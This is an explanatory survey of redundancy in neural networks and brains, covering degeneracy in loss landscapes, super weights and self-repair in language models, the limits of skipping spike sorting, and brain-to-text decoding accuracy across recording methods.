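1. Take the trained parameters, θ*, and a set of example inputs. For any altered parameters, the behavioral loss is half the average squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's.
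2. Find the directions in which a small change to the parameters raises this loss most steeply, and rank them. Mathematically, they are the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.
3. Start from a reference point, θ_ref, such as zero for every parameter, and restore the trained values along the k steepest directions only: θ̂ₖ = θ_ref + Πₖ(θ* − θ_ref), where Πₖ is the projection onto those directions.
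4. The behavioral recovery rank is the smallest k for which the restored network reaches a chosen level of performance.

In the tiny network, the steepest direction is (1, 1), and the loss is flat along (1, −1). Restoring only the (1, 1) component of the trained weights (5, 1) gives (3, 3), which also produces 6x. The rank is therefore 1, even though pruning cannot remove either weight.

Matveev and colleagues applied the measure to "student" networks that learned to imitate a random "teacher" network with ten hidden units. The students had between 3 and 20 hidden units, and each extra unit added 21 parameters. The rank rose by 10.8 directions per added unit below the teacher's width, but by only 1.7 above it. Three standard pruning methods still had to keep more parameters as the students grew past that width. Matveev and colleagues' explanation is that a single direction can combine parameters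 from all the hidden units, whereas pruning can only delete particular weights or units.

Some of this gap arose because the remaining weights were not adjusted after pruning. When they refitted the output weights after each deletion, which in the tiny network would mean setting w₁ to 6 once w₂ had gone, removing whole units exposed much more of the redundancy. The number of parameters kept by that method then stopped growing with width, although it kept growing for the two methods that delete single weights. Whether the rank levels off also depends on the task and the standard of performance. It did not level off when they required a very close match to the teacher, or on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where it grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The calculation takes a lot of computing power, and all the networks were small.

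Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) introduced the behavioral loss in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They treat this freedom as an obstacle to understanding networks. The weights (5, 1), (3, 3) and (−100, 106) all produce 6x, so asking why w₁ is 5 would mean trying to explain an accident of training, which is a reason not to interpret weights one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues instead look for a description of the network's inner structure that stays the same when the weights change without affecting the output.

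### Weights that a language model cannot lose

Language models also tolerate heavy pruning. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Jaiswal and colleagues, who deleted the smallest weights from pretrained transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They could remove 30% to 50% of the weights without retraining, but performance collapsed beyond a sharp threshold.

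A few weights, however, are indispensable. In 2025, Yu and colleagues identified "super weights", single numbers among billions whose removal ruins a language model. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test by setting the published super weights to zero and measuring the change in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words) a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and 3,663-fold in the smaller OLMo-1B. Zeroing the super weights also ruined three other models.

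In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because a weight's size may be a poor guide to its importance. Yu and colleagues had found theirs by tracing unusual spikes in activation. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights were among those producing the largest spikes in each of 1,000 text samples.

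In image classifiers, weight size was a better guide to a neuron's importance. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that two ResNets fell to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the level of random guessing, after losing the tenth of their neurons with the highest weights. Twenty more rounds of training did not restore their accuracy, but the networks recovered from the loss of any other tenth.

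The spikes are part of a wider phenomenon called massive activations, in which a few activations for a few tokens are vastly larger than the rest. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to a single layer, where they emerge abruptly. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, massive activations produce nearly constant internal states that persist from layer to layer, and so act like extra model parameters.

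If that is right, massive activations weaken premise 1 less than they first seem to. A quantity that stays the same whatever the input carries no information about the input. An observer who failed to record it would lose almost no information about the input, though the model can't work without it. The content of a text can therefore be spread over many units even though the computation depends on a few fixed numbers.

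Massive activations can also make a network look simpler than it is. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the step that creates them for the marker at the start of a text also eliminated two other effects: the attention sink, a token that draws a large share of the model's attention regardless of its meaning, and compression, a stretch of layers in which the activations vary along very few directions. Low dimensionality therefore doesn't always indicate that many units overlap, since a few enormous values can produce it by themselves.

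Super weights also turned out to be poor targets for retraining, even though the model depends on them most. Subramanian and colleagues retrained OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions while allowing only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights to change, a set meant to capture the super weights. Accuracy fell from about 61% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers, accuracy rose to about 64%. LoRA, which makes small coordinated changes across whole layers, reached about 67%.

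### Self-repair

Ablation can also mislead because, when a researcher removes one component, a later one that had been contributing little can take over its function. McGrath and colleagues described this effect, known as self-repair, in 2023, and Rushing and Nanda examined it further in 2024. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) study it in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

The best-documented case is in GPT-2-small, an early language model. After a text such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, help produce the correct name. The model's score for "Mary" normally exceeds its score for "John" by 2.57. Removing all three reduces that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9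 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

A researcher who ablated components one by one would therefore underrate both groups. The three main heads would seem unimportant because the backups compensate when they are removed, and the backups would seem unimportant because the main heads are still working. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact network, even together with the effect of ablating each component by itself, can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a useless component.

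Gong and colleagues' method removes the main heads and then measures how much more each remaining head matters than before. It ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that uses only the intact network and 0.5 for guessing. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the probability fell to about 0.40, so these backups respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general. Holding the heads that the method had picked out at their normal outputs after the removal sharply reduced the margin, which confirms that they were compensating for the loss. The method also picked out useful backups better than chance in eight models other than GPT-2-small.

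Self-repair confirms that more than one component can do the same job, although it is closer to degeneracy than to overlapping information, since the backups do little until the main heads fail. Removing parts becomes a less reliable way to change what a system does as its redundancy increases. If a developer deletes the components that produce an unwanted behaviour, the behaviour may continue through backups that no test of the intact model had revealed, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the deleted components had little to do with it.

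### What average accuracy can hide

Most claims that a network can do without some of its units are based on average scores. If one test question in a thousand requires a certain skill, losing that skill lowers average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Pruning could therefore remove a rare ability, or a rare refusal to do something harmful, without anyone noticing.

The standard of success can also be loose. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, keeping 90% of its accuracy means falling to 81%, which nearly doubles the number of errors. Two networks can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Casper and colleagues counted changed answers for this reason, but they kept removing units until a fifth of the answers had changed.

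When Nanda and colleagues discarded units, most of the drop in accuracy occurred in a few classes, so the average over all classes understated the harm to those few. They warn that using random subsets of units to save computation may treat some classes unfairly.

The apparent damage also depends on the test. After OLMo-7B lost its super weights, its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but its accuracy on the multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a model can still rank the correct answer as the most probable of four fixed options even when its ability to generate text is badly degraded.

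*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes a small synthetic case in which a network loses one ability but keeps another. The networks had learned to read inputs in two formats, one literally and the other inverted. In one of five trained networks, deleting the contribution of a single attention head made the network invert the literal format 93% of the time, while it still read the inverted format correctly 96% of the time. After part of a neighbouring component was also deleted, the network read the literal format correctly 99.7% of the time but read the inverted format literally 98% of the time. Testing only one format would have missed one of these two failures.

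## Recovering a brain's population state from mixed signals

Unlike the readout of an artificial network, an electrode in a brain mixes the spikes of several neurons. Premise 2, that a modest number of samples or sums recovers what matters, therefore has to hold despite that mixing. The best evidence that it can comes from Trautmann and colleagues, who compared recordings from monkey motor cortex with and without sorting the spikes by neuron, and offered a mathematical explanation for why the two looked so similar.

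### From voltage to sorted spikes

*From End to End* (Bod, Rokai and colleagues, 2022) puts the recording range of a single wire electrode at about 140 micrometres. Several active neurons usually lie within that range. Those close to the tip produce large voltage deflections, while those further away produce small ones that blend into the background. To sort the spikes, researchers cut out the waveform around each threshold crossing, describe it by a few features, such as height and width, and attribute each group of similar waveforms to one presumed neuron.

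*A Study of Deep Clustering in Spike Sorting* (Ardelean and Portase, 2025) uses a common comparison between spike sorting and trying to pick out one person's words at a cocktail party while others talk. Spikes from two cells can overlap, and a cell's waveform changes if the electrode drifts. According to Trautmann and colleagues, a skilled person needs several hours to sort 100 channels by hand, and different experts often reach different results. Sorting 1,000 channels by hand could take over 100 hours.

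Without spike sorting, a researcher has only one count of threshold crossings per channel. The count includes "hash", the small spikes that nobody can assign to a particular cell and that sorting normally discards. How much noise it also includes depends on the threshold. *Unsupervised pipeline for the identification of cortical excitatory and inhibitory neurons* reports that in recordings from the mouse prefrontal cortex, noise could account for most of the signal at three standard deviations from the mean, and spikes began to stand out at around four. Trautmann and colleagues used thresholds of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 times the root mean square of the voltage, which is nearly the same scale. They consider 3.5 strict enough to reject noise.

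### Why random sums can preserve a shape

Suppose a researcher replaces the activity of a million neurons with 2,000 sums, each weighting the neurons at random. In a single sum, the difference between two population states will be too large or too small by chance. These errors average out over many sums, so the distance between the two lists of sums, after rescaling, is close to the distance between the original states.

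Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli (2016), in *Random projections of random manifolds*, give a limit on the risk for one pair of states. With M sums, the probability that the distance is wrong by more than a small fraction ε is at most

2e^(−Mε²/4)

For an error of 20%, this limit is 1.3% with 500 sums and 0.009% with 1,000. Because the risk falls so steeply, one set of sums can preserve a huge number of distances at once. Mathematicians call this result the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, after the two who published it in 1984. For P states, the lemma guarantees that every pairwise distance will be within ε of the truth, except with probability δ, if

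M ≥ (8 ln P + 4 ln(2/δ)) / ε²

With ε at 20% and δ at 5%, 100 states need about 1,290 sums, while 10,000 states need only about 2,210. The formula does not include the number of neurons in the brain, so if the lemma applied to electrodes without qualification, that number would be no obstacle to reading the brain's state.

Experimenters who record from 100 or 200 channels still fall well short of 1,290. However, the lemma makes no assumptions about how the states are arranged, and during a movement they lie along smooth paths. Neighbouring points on a path have nearly the same error, so only the number of clearly different stretches counts. The guarantee is also cautious. In simulations with smooth random surfaces, Lahiri and colleagues found that the number of sums required was roughly

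M ≈ (1.2 ln V + 2.5K) / ε²

where K is the number of dimensions of the surface itself, which is 1 for a path, and V is its size relative to the distance over which it bends appreciably. A path with a V of 80 would need about 190 sums to keep the error within 20%. Two Utah arrays, the needle grids used in much of this research, provide 192 channels.

### How distortion grows with the task

Trautmann and colleagues define distortion as the largest fractional error in the distance between any two points on the paths, after the best overall rescaling. If two states are 10 units apart in the space of neurons and 8 apart in the rescaled space of channels, that pair is off by 20%. The typical error is usually well below the largest one. The theory predicts that

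ε² ∝ (1/M) ln(CT/τ)

where M is the number of channels, C the number of conditions (such as different reaches), T the duration of each path, and τ the time it takes for a path to bend appreciably.

Suppose a monkey makes 8 different reaches lasting 1 second each, τ is 0.1 seconds, and 96 channels give a distortion of 20%. Then CT/τ is 80, and its natural logarithm is 4.38. The table shows the effect of doubling the channels and then also doubling the number of reaches.

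| | M | C | ln(CT/τ)/M | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 8 | 0.0456 | 20% |
| Twice the channels | 192 | 8 | 0.0228 | 14.1% |
| Twice the reaches as well | 192 | 16 | 0.0264 | 15.2% |

Doubling the number of channels halves the squared distortion, while doubling the number of reaches raises it by only 16%. A modest increase in channels can therefore offset a large increase in reaches, as long as the added movements are as smooth as the original ones.

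In the recordings, squared distortion did rise linearly with ln(CT/τ)/M, but the slope and intercept differed between datasets. Trautmann and colleagues attribute this partly to hash, which carries both signal and noise. Signal variance was 1.9 times noise variance in one dataset and 1.3 times in another, and the noisier dataset had more distortion. The law therefore describes how distortion changes with the design of an experiment, but predicting the amount of distortion in a new brain area requires measurements from that area.

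An electrode's signal also differs from the random sums in the lemma, which can include any neuron, with a positive or negative weight. An electrode only adds signals, and only from nearby neurons. Trautmann and colleagues treat its sum as random because they assume that these neurons have unrelated tuning. They also limit their claim to cells that the electrodes can already detect. If the electrodes miss a group of neurons that behaves differently, both the sorted and the unsorted data will be misleading. The reanalysis therefore tests whether mixing the recorded cells does harm, but does not test how well those cells represent the millions around them.

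### When neighbours cancel

Unrelated tuning among the units on a channel is good enough because the errors from mixing them tend to balance over many channels. Suppose two channels each pick up two units. As the population moves from one state to another, the units on the first channel change by +3 and −1 spikes, and those on the second by +3 and +1. With all four units recorded separately, the squared distance between the states is 9 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 20. The channel totals change by 2 and 4, so their squared distance is 4 + 16, which is also 20. The first channel's contribution is 6 too low and the second's is 6 too high.

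They don't balance if neighbours oppose each other on every channel. The earlier formula for the variance of a sum, Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ], applies here too, if σ² stands for how much a unit's average rate varies with the direction of reach and ρ for the correlation between two units' tuning. For six units with a ρ of −0.2,

6σ²[1 + 5 × (−0.2)] = 0

The channel's count is then the same for every direction of hand movement, because increases in some units' firing cancel decreases in others. This happens, for example, when six units have cosine-shaped tuning and preferred directions spaced 60 degrees apart around a circle. Each unit has a correlation of 0.5 with each of its two neighbours, −0.5 with each of the next two units, and −1 with the opposite unit. These five correlations average −0.2.

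Trautmann and colleagues simulated 200 channels with six units each. When ρ was 0.8 or zero, the path drawn from the channels closely resembled the one drawn from single units. When ρ was −0.2, so that units on the same channel tended to oppose each other, the path was badly distorted. They found no such opposition among neighbouring neurons in their recordings, but it can arise elsewhere or during particular events. *Retrosplenial cortex and aversive conditioning*, a review of recordings from rabbits, notes the same risk for summed signals.

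Uncorrelated tuning leaves the shape of the average path intact, but mixing can still make it harder to tell where on the path the brain is at a given moment. When ρ is zero, the variation in the channel's rate is √6, or about 2.4, times that of a single unit, but the independent noise grows by the same factor, so the channel is about as informative as one of its units alone. By the formulas that Trautmann and colleagues used for decoding error, a decoder with access to the six units separately would have an error about 2.4 times smaller.

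### Three reaching studies without sorting

Trautmann and colleagues tested the idea by repeating three published analyses of monkeys reaching for targets, using threshold crossings in place of sorted neurons. The recordings came from the primary motor cortex and the dorsal premotor cortex, a neighbouring area involved in preparing movements.

In the first study, from 2014, Ames and colleagues found that the population state can bypass the preparatory state before a reach when the monkey has no time to prepare. Threshold crossings gave the same result, as did two artificial versions of the data. One contained only the spikes that sorting had discarded, which suggests that hash carries much the same information as the larger spikes. The other summed sorted neurons at random, which separates the effect of mixing from that of extra cells.

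The second study was a harder test because it depended on timing. In 2012, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues had reported that the population state rotates during a reach, with many neurons briefly oscillating. Adding up the activity of neurons that oscillate out of step could have cancelled the rotation. With sorted neurons, the plane that best displayed the rotation captured 23% of the variance in the activity. With threshold crossings, the figure was 23% at the two looser thresholds and 21% at the strictest. Different rotations could produce the same percentages, but the paths also looked alike, and a separate measure of how closely the activity resembled a pure rotation gave similar values.

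The third study, by Kaufman and colleagues in 2014, tested whether animals prepare movements using activity along output-null directions, which does not affect the muscles. If they do, activity before the movement should vary more along those directions than along output-potent ones. The table gives the ratio between these two amounts of variation and the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real difference.

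| Signal | Output-null to output-potent ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted neurons | 5.6 | 0.021 |
| Crossings at 3.5 × root mean square | 3.84 | 0.048 |
| Crossings at 4.0 × | 2.01 | 0.269 |
| Crossings at 4.5 × | 1.93 | 0.554 |

Trautmann and colleagues count this as a successful replication, but the result is fragile. The p-value fell below the usual 0.05 cutoff only at the loosest threshold, and only after they removed noisy or weakly responding channels. Before that, it was 0.065. When they excluded the first burst of activity after the target appeared, the p-value was 0.042 at the middle threshold and 0.119 at the strictest.

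They blame a lack of statistical power, since the analysis divides just six dimensions into two halves and they had only 192 channels. The pattern across thresholds is consistent with that explanation. A stricter threshold lets in fewer cells, so if mixing were the main problem, the strictest threshold should have come closest to the sorted result. Instead, its result was the furthest away, perhaps because it also discarded the most spikes. The ratio stayed above 1 at every threshold, but the effect shrank by between a third and about two thirds, so it is hard to be confident about it.

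Trautmann and colleagues also made new recordings with Neuropixels probes, whose sites are so close together that one neuron usually appears on several of them. This makes sorting more reliable, but it also means the probe provides fewer independent sums than it has channels, and its unsorted data were more distorted than data from the Utah arrays. If the data won't be sorted, it is better to spread a fixed number of electrodes over more tissue.

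All three studies share authors with the reanalysis, and all involve macaques making simple reaches. The analyses mostly used activity averaged over many repetitions of the same reach, which removes much of the noise that would degrade decoding from a single reach.

### The conditions for skipping the sort

Trautmann and colleagues expect threshold crossings to be adequate for studying a population when the following hold.

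- The activity has few dimensions compared with the number of channels. In simple reaching tasks, 10 to 15 dimensions capture 90% of the variation in the averaged activity.
- It changes smoothly over time and between conditions.
- The paths are short, lasting up to a few seconds, and there are not too many of them.
- There are enough channels, and they pick up largely different neurons.
- Neurons on the same channel do not have opposed tuning.
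- Hash does not swamp the signal from the identifiable cells.

The Simons Foundation's *How Important Is Spike Sorting?* uses the list to advise experimenters to keep trials short, use few conditions and record from many independent electrodes. Several items on the list depend on the experiment as much as on the brain. A monkey that makes the same eight reaches all day will produce simpler neural activity than one climbing a tree, and Trautmann and colleagues accept that the low dimensionality may partly reflect the narrow range of behaviour tested. They also leave open how many channels sensory areas would need, since activity there can have many more dimensions.

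A small distortion in the overall shape can also hide a small signal completely. Suppose two population states differ by 100 spikes along one direction and by 5 along another at right angles to it. The distance between them is √(100² + 5²), or about 100.1, so the second direction adds only about 0.1. A 10% error in that distance would be about 10 spikes, twice the size of the smaller signal. Trautmann and colleagues warn that signals accounting for little of the total variance may have larger relative distortions.

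### Beyond the motor cortex

Recordings from the frontal eye field, an area at the front of the brain that helps direct the gaze, can test which signals remain when the activity of several neurons is mixed. Seo, Bharmauria and colleagues (2024), in *Multiunit Frontal Eye Field Activity Codes the Visuomotor Transformation*, trained two monkeys to remember where a dot had flashed and then look there. The monkeys often missed slightly, so the researchers could distinguish activity that followed the target's position from activity that followed where the gaze landed. They placed each response on a scale from 0 (target) to 1 (gaze).

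Sorted neurons and unsorted threshold crossings both showed the main shift from target to gaze. On a scale from target to gaze, both averaged 0.13 when the target appeared. When the eyes moved, the average was 0.57 for sorted neurons and 0.77 for unsorted signals. The shift looked cleaner in the unsorted signals because they had lost some of the exceptions. A minority of sorted neurons predicted the coming gaze as soon as the target appeared, and some still encoded the target's position while the eyes moved. Seo and colleagues report that both groups disappeared from the unsorted data, along with a difference between two types of cell during the delay. The loss of the early prediction was small, though, since 19% of sorted visual responses and 16% of unsorted ones were closer to gaze than to target.

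Summing the sorted neurons from each site reproduced neither pattern. Seo and colleagues take this to mean that sorting discards meaningful information. However, their unsorted signal probably came from cells up to 100 to 200 micrometres from the electrode, compared with about 50 micrometres for sorted cells, so much of it came from neurons they had never isolated. The comparison therefore changes both the mixing and the set of cells. The results support the idea that a dominant message survives pooling, but Seo and colleagues recorded with one electrode at a time, so they could not test whether many channels together preserve the geometry of a population state.

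*Assessing the Information Content of Individual Spikes in Population-Level Models* (Ghahari and Eden, 2025) avoids sorting in a different way. It analyses recordings from two rats in a W-shaped maze, taken from the hippocampus, a brain region whose neurons signal an animal's location. Its "clusterless" decoder estimates the rat's position without deciding which neuron fired each spike. Instead, it measures the spike's height on four closely spaced wires and estimates how often spikes with those heights occurred at each place in the maze. Considered alone, the small spikes that sorters usually discard were less informative about the rat's position than the large ones, but once the decoder had taken all earlier spikes into account, a small spike added about as much information as a large one.

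This is evidence for keeping small spikes, but not for adding all the spikes together, because the four heights carry much of the information that would distinguish one cell from another, and a plain count would discard it. In *Bypassing spike sorting*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) tested a decoder that also uses features of unsorted spikes. On recordings from several animals and types of probe, it consistently outperformed decoders that used sorted neurons or plain threshold crossings. Mixing therefore loses information that a decoder could have used. Sorting also loses some, because it forces a yes-or-no decision about spikes whose origin is uncertain.

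Ventura's earlier *Spike Train Decoding without Spike Sorting* proposed a method that needs only the thresholded spikes, not their waveforms. In calculations and simulations, it performed about as well as decoding after sorting, and sometimes better.

### The case for sorting

Researchers who defend sorting mostly want to answer questions other than what state the population is in. Bod and colleagues argue that collecting spikes without attributing them to neurons reveals little about how populations represent information or how their activity is correlated. Trautmann and colleagues agree that sorting is necessary for studying the tuning of single neurons, the precise relative timing of different neurons' spikes, or the types of cell involved. For example, an unsorted channel that responds to both faces and sounds might contain one neuron that responds to both, or two neurons that each respond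 to one.

Keller, Chen and colleagues (2016) object in *The Limited Utility of Multiunit Data in Differentiating Neuronal Population Activity* that unsorted activity does not identify which types of neuron are firing. They consider that knowledge often critical for understanding what a circuit is doing. For example, a rise in the total count could come from cells that excite their neighbours or from cells that inhibit them, with opposite effects on the rest of the circuit. Unsorted activity can also hide differences in timing between cell types, such as the one Seo and colleagues found only after sorting.

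There is also some evidence that individual units matter for decoding itself. *Slow Firing Single Units Are Essential for Optimal Decoding of Silent Speech* reports that leaving out single units recorded from people with implants, even units that rarely fired, reduced accuracy. This is evidence against complete redundancy, because the omitted units carried information that the remaining units did not. But it does not measure what a decoder loses when it receives the same units as a sum, since threshold crossings would still have counted the omitted units' spikes, mixed with others.

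## Brain-computer interfaces at different recording resolutions

Devices that turn brain activity into text are a practical test of premise 2, that a modest number of samples or sums recovers what matters. Researchers usually know which words the user intended, so they can count the words the device got wrong. The most accurate devices record from inside the cortex and work without spike sorting. Others pool thousands or millions of neurons in each channel and make many more mistakes, although pooling is only one of the reasons.

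### How many neurons one channel pools

The human cortex is a folded sheet about 2.5 mm thick, with an area of about 2,000 square centimetres, and contains roughly 16 billion neurons. That is about 80,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre of surface, or 32,000 per cubic millimetre.

An electrode inside the cortex picks up the combined spikes of a few to a few dozen neurons. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) count how often the voltage on each electrode crosses a threshold. They also measure its spike-band power, which is the average squared voltage between 250 and 5,000 hertz, the range in which spikes appear. Spikes too small to cross the threshold still raise spike-band power.

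Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses contacts that rest on the surface of the cortex. A contact that picks up activity from an area of one to nine square millimetres pools signals from 80,000 to 720,000 neurons.

Functional ultrasound and functional MRI both detect changes in blood supply, which increases where neurons are active. Ultrasound can distinguish points about 0.1 mm apart, and a cube of that width contains only about 30 neurons. The cubes in functional MRI are often 2 to 3 mm wide and contain roughly 250,000 to 850,000 neurons. Both methods combine activity from an area wider than one cube, because one blood vessel can serve several cubes. They also combine activity over time, because blood supply takes seconds to respond.

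Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head, and electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. In both, each sensor adds up contributions from millions of neurons, and the area of cortex it covers has no sharp boundary. Tens of thousands of neurons must be active in synchrony to produce a detectable signal.

### Leading results

Card and colleagues placed 256 electrodes in the speech motor cortex of a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling the muscles. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates the probability of each English phoneme (speech sound) every 80 milliseconds, and a language model works out the most likely words. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, at an average of 56 words per minute. In tests with set sentences, the decoder got more than 99% of words right when he tried to use his voice,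 at about 31 words per minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which he found easier, accuracy was 96.5% at about 50 words per minute. In everyday use, he rated 53% of sentences as entirely correct without editing.

Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues also recorded from inside the cortex while two people with paralysis attempted the finger movements of typing (*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, 2026). One participant reached 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Rock-Torcivia (*Brain implant lets paralyzed patients type with their thoughts at near-able-bodied speeds*, 2026).

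In 2023, Metzger and colleagues decoded attempted speech using 253 surface electrode contacts, as listed in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026). Their result is the fastest in the table below, but the vocabulary was limited to 1,024 words. Yang and colleagues found no established decoding of language from functional ultrasound. The best evidence for ultrasound comes from a 2023 *Nature Neuroscience* paper by Griggs, Norman and colleagues, in which two macaques used it to choose among up to eight directions of movement.

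Researchers at Meta have used MEG to decode what healthy volunteers type. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces their decoder, Brain2Qwerty, and reports tests with both MEG and EEG. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version, trained on ten hours of MEG from each of nine people.

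Tang and colleagues (2023) used functional MRI to reconstruct stories that volunteers were hearing. Their decoder recovers the gist but seldom the wording. For example, when a speaker said she didn't have her driving licence yet, the decoder produced a statement that she had not started learning to drive. Almost every word of such a paraphrase counts as an error when scored word by word.

| Recording | Neurons per channel, roughly | Participants and task | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Error |
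|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the cortex | A few to dozens | 1 man with ALS, attempted speech | 125,000 words | 31 aloud, 50 silently | Under 1% of words aloud, 3.5% silently |
| Electrodes in the cortex | A few to dozens | Better result of 2 people with paralysis, attempted typing | Free typing | 22 | 1.6% of words |
| Electrodes on the surface | 80,000 to 720,000 | 1 person with paralysis, attempted speech | 1,024 words | 78 | 25.5% of words |
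| Functional ultrasound | 30 or more | 2 monkeys, planned movements | 8 directions | None | No language result |
| MEG | Millions | 9 healthy people, real typing | Free sentences | Not in real time | 39% of words |
| EEG | Millions | 20 healthy people, real typing | Set sentences | Not in real time | 67% of characters |
| Functional MRI | 250,000 to 850,000 | 3 healthy people, listening | Free text | Not in real time | 92% to 94% of words |

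### Why the table is not a clean test of resolution

Vocabulary size alone can greatly change a speech decoder's error rate. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023), a woman with ALS attempted to speak while electrodes in her cortex recorded threshold crossings and spike-band power. The decoder got 23.8% of words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, but only 9.1% with a 50-word vocabulary. The smaller vocabulary gave the language model fewer words to choose from. The neural signal was no clearer, since the phoneme error rate before the language model's corrections was 21.4% in the small-vocabulary tests and 19.7% in the large-vocabulary ones.

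Language models also account for much of the accuracy with large vocabularies. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) decoded recordings from the man in Card and colleagues' study without a language model and got 23.8% of characters wrong. The home system used a different decoder and different sentences, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the language model. Still, someone who sees only the finished text will overestimate how much the electrodes captured.

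The MEG results show the same effect within one study. *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* (The Decoder) reports that adding a fine-tuned language model reduced the word error from 55% to 39% but raised the character error from 28% to 31%. When the brain signal is unclear, the model tends to produce a fluent sentence anyway. For the participant with the worst results, "cars are not allowed on this road" became "had she not fallen down the stairs". In the first version, the language model sometimes helped in a way that the brain signal could not explain. One participant mistyped at least five letters of a Spanish sentence, and Lévy and colleagues' decoder still produced the intended sentence.

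A decoder may also learn from the timing of the task instead of from brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested Brain2Qwerty by replacing the MEG data with synthetic signals that kept only the way the recording was cut into windows. Average accuracy across characters fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, close to the 3.45% expected by chance, so the typing result depends on brain activity.

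The studies also differ in how much data they had. The nine MEG volunteers typed 22,000 sentences, or about 2,400 each. *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026) reports 10,948 sentences in the public recordings from Card and colleagues' participant. But the MEG volunteers had the advantage of actually moving their fingers, which people with paralysis can only attempt to do.

Functional MRI comes last, mainly because it is slow, even though one of its voxels pools fewer neurons than an MEG sensor. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* explains that every word within a window of several seconds affects each image, so the decoder cannot separate them. A slow signal can still reveal the gist because the meaning of a passage changes more slowly than its words. Tang and colleagues also decoded language separately from several networks of cortical areas in each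 hemisphere. At this scale, the brain carries overlapping information that a coarse method can use. Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity* describes a similar method that writes captions for what a person is seeing or picturing.

### What happens when researchers remove channels

A better test of premise 2 keeps the person, task and decoder the same and changes only the number of channels. Willett and colleagues did this by retraining their decoder on subsets of the electrodes. Each doubling of the number of electrodes multiplied the word error by about 0.57. For N electrodes, compared with a starting number N₀, this gives

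E(N) = E(N₀) × 0.57^(log₂(N/N₀)) ≈ E(N₀) × (N/N₀)^(−0.81)

In a related test, the error was 21% with both electrode arrays in the speech area. By the formula, the error would be about 37% with half as many electrodes, about 65% with a quarter as many, and 12% with twice as many. Willett and colleagues caution that the trend may not continue beyond the number of electrodes they tested.

The error rose steeply as electrodes were lost, so the channels were not fully redundant, and this decoder had not yet reached the point where more channels add little. The slope doesn't directly measure the overlap between neurons, because the error also depends on the language model. It can repair a sentence with a few wrong phonemes but not one with many, so a small loss of signal can cause a large rise in word errors.

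Which electrodes remain also matters. Used alone, the array in the lower part of the speech area gave an error of 32%, lower than the 37% that the formula predicts for half the electrodes. Willett and colleagues also placed two arrays in area 44, part of Broca's area, which textbooks have long linked to speech. They left those arrays out because they contained almost no usable information about the words, and doubling the number of channels there would have helped little.

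Comparisons between people are less informative. *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* describes two stroke patients whose decoders classified words with 87.7% and 98.5% accuracy, and attributes the difference to the second patient having more electrodes, spaced more closely. But the patients' brains and the placement of their electrodes also differed.

MEG shows the opposite pattern. The Decoder reports that half the sensors gave nearly the full performance. This is probably due to the sensors rather than the neurons, so the result may not support premise 2 better than the implant data do. Magnetic fields spread out before they leave the head, so neighbouring sensors measure much the same mixture. Removing some of them loses little information, and adding more would do little to separate the sources. When performance barely changes with the number of channels, it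 can therefore mean that a few channels capture nearly everything the method can detect, while the method misses most of what the brain contains.

Lévy and colleagues compared MEG and EEG using the same task and decoder, and found a character error of 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. The worst MEG participant had an error of 45%, still lower than the best EEG participant's 61%. The study had 35 participants, 20 for each method, so only about five people can have done both, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from the choice of volunteers. Both methods pool signals from huge numbers of neurons, but the skull smears electrical signals much more than magnetic ones. The number of neurons each sensor pools therefore matters less here than how distinct the sensors' signals are from one another.

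### When the same movement produces different activity

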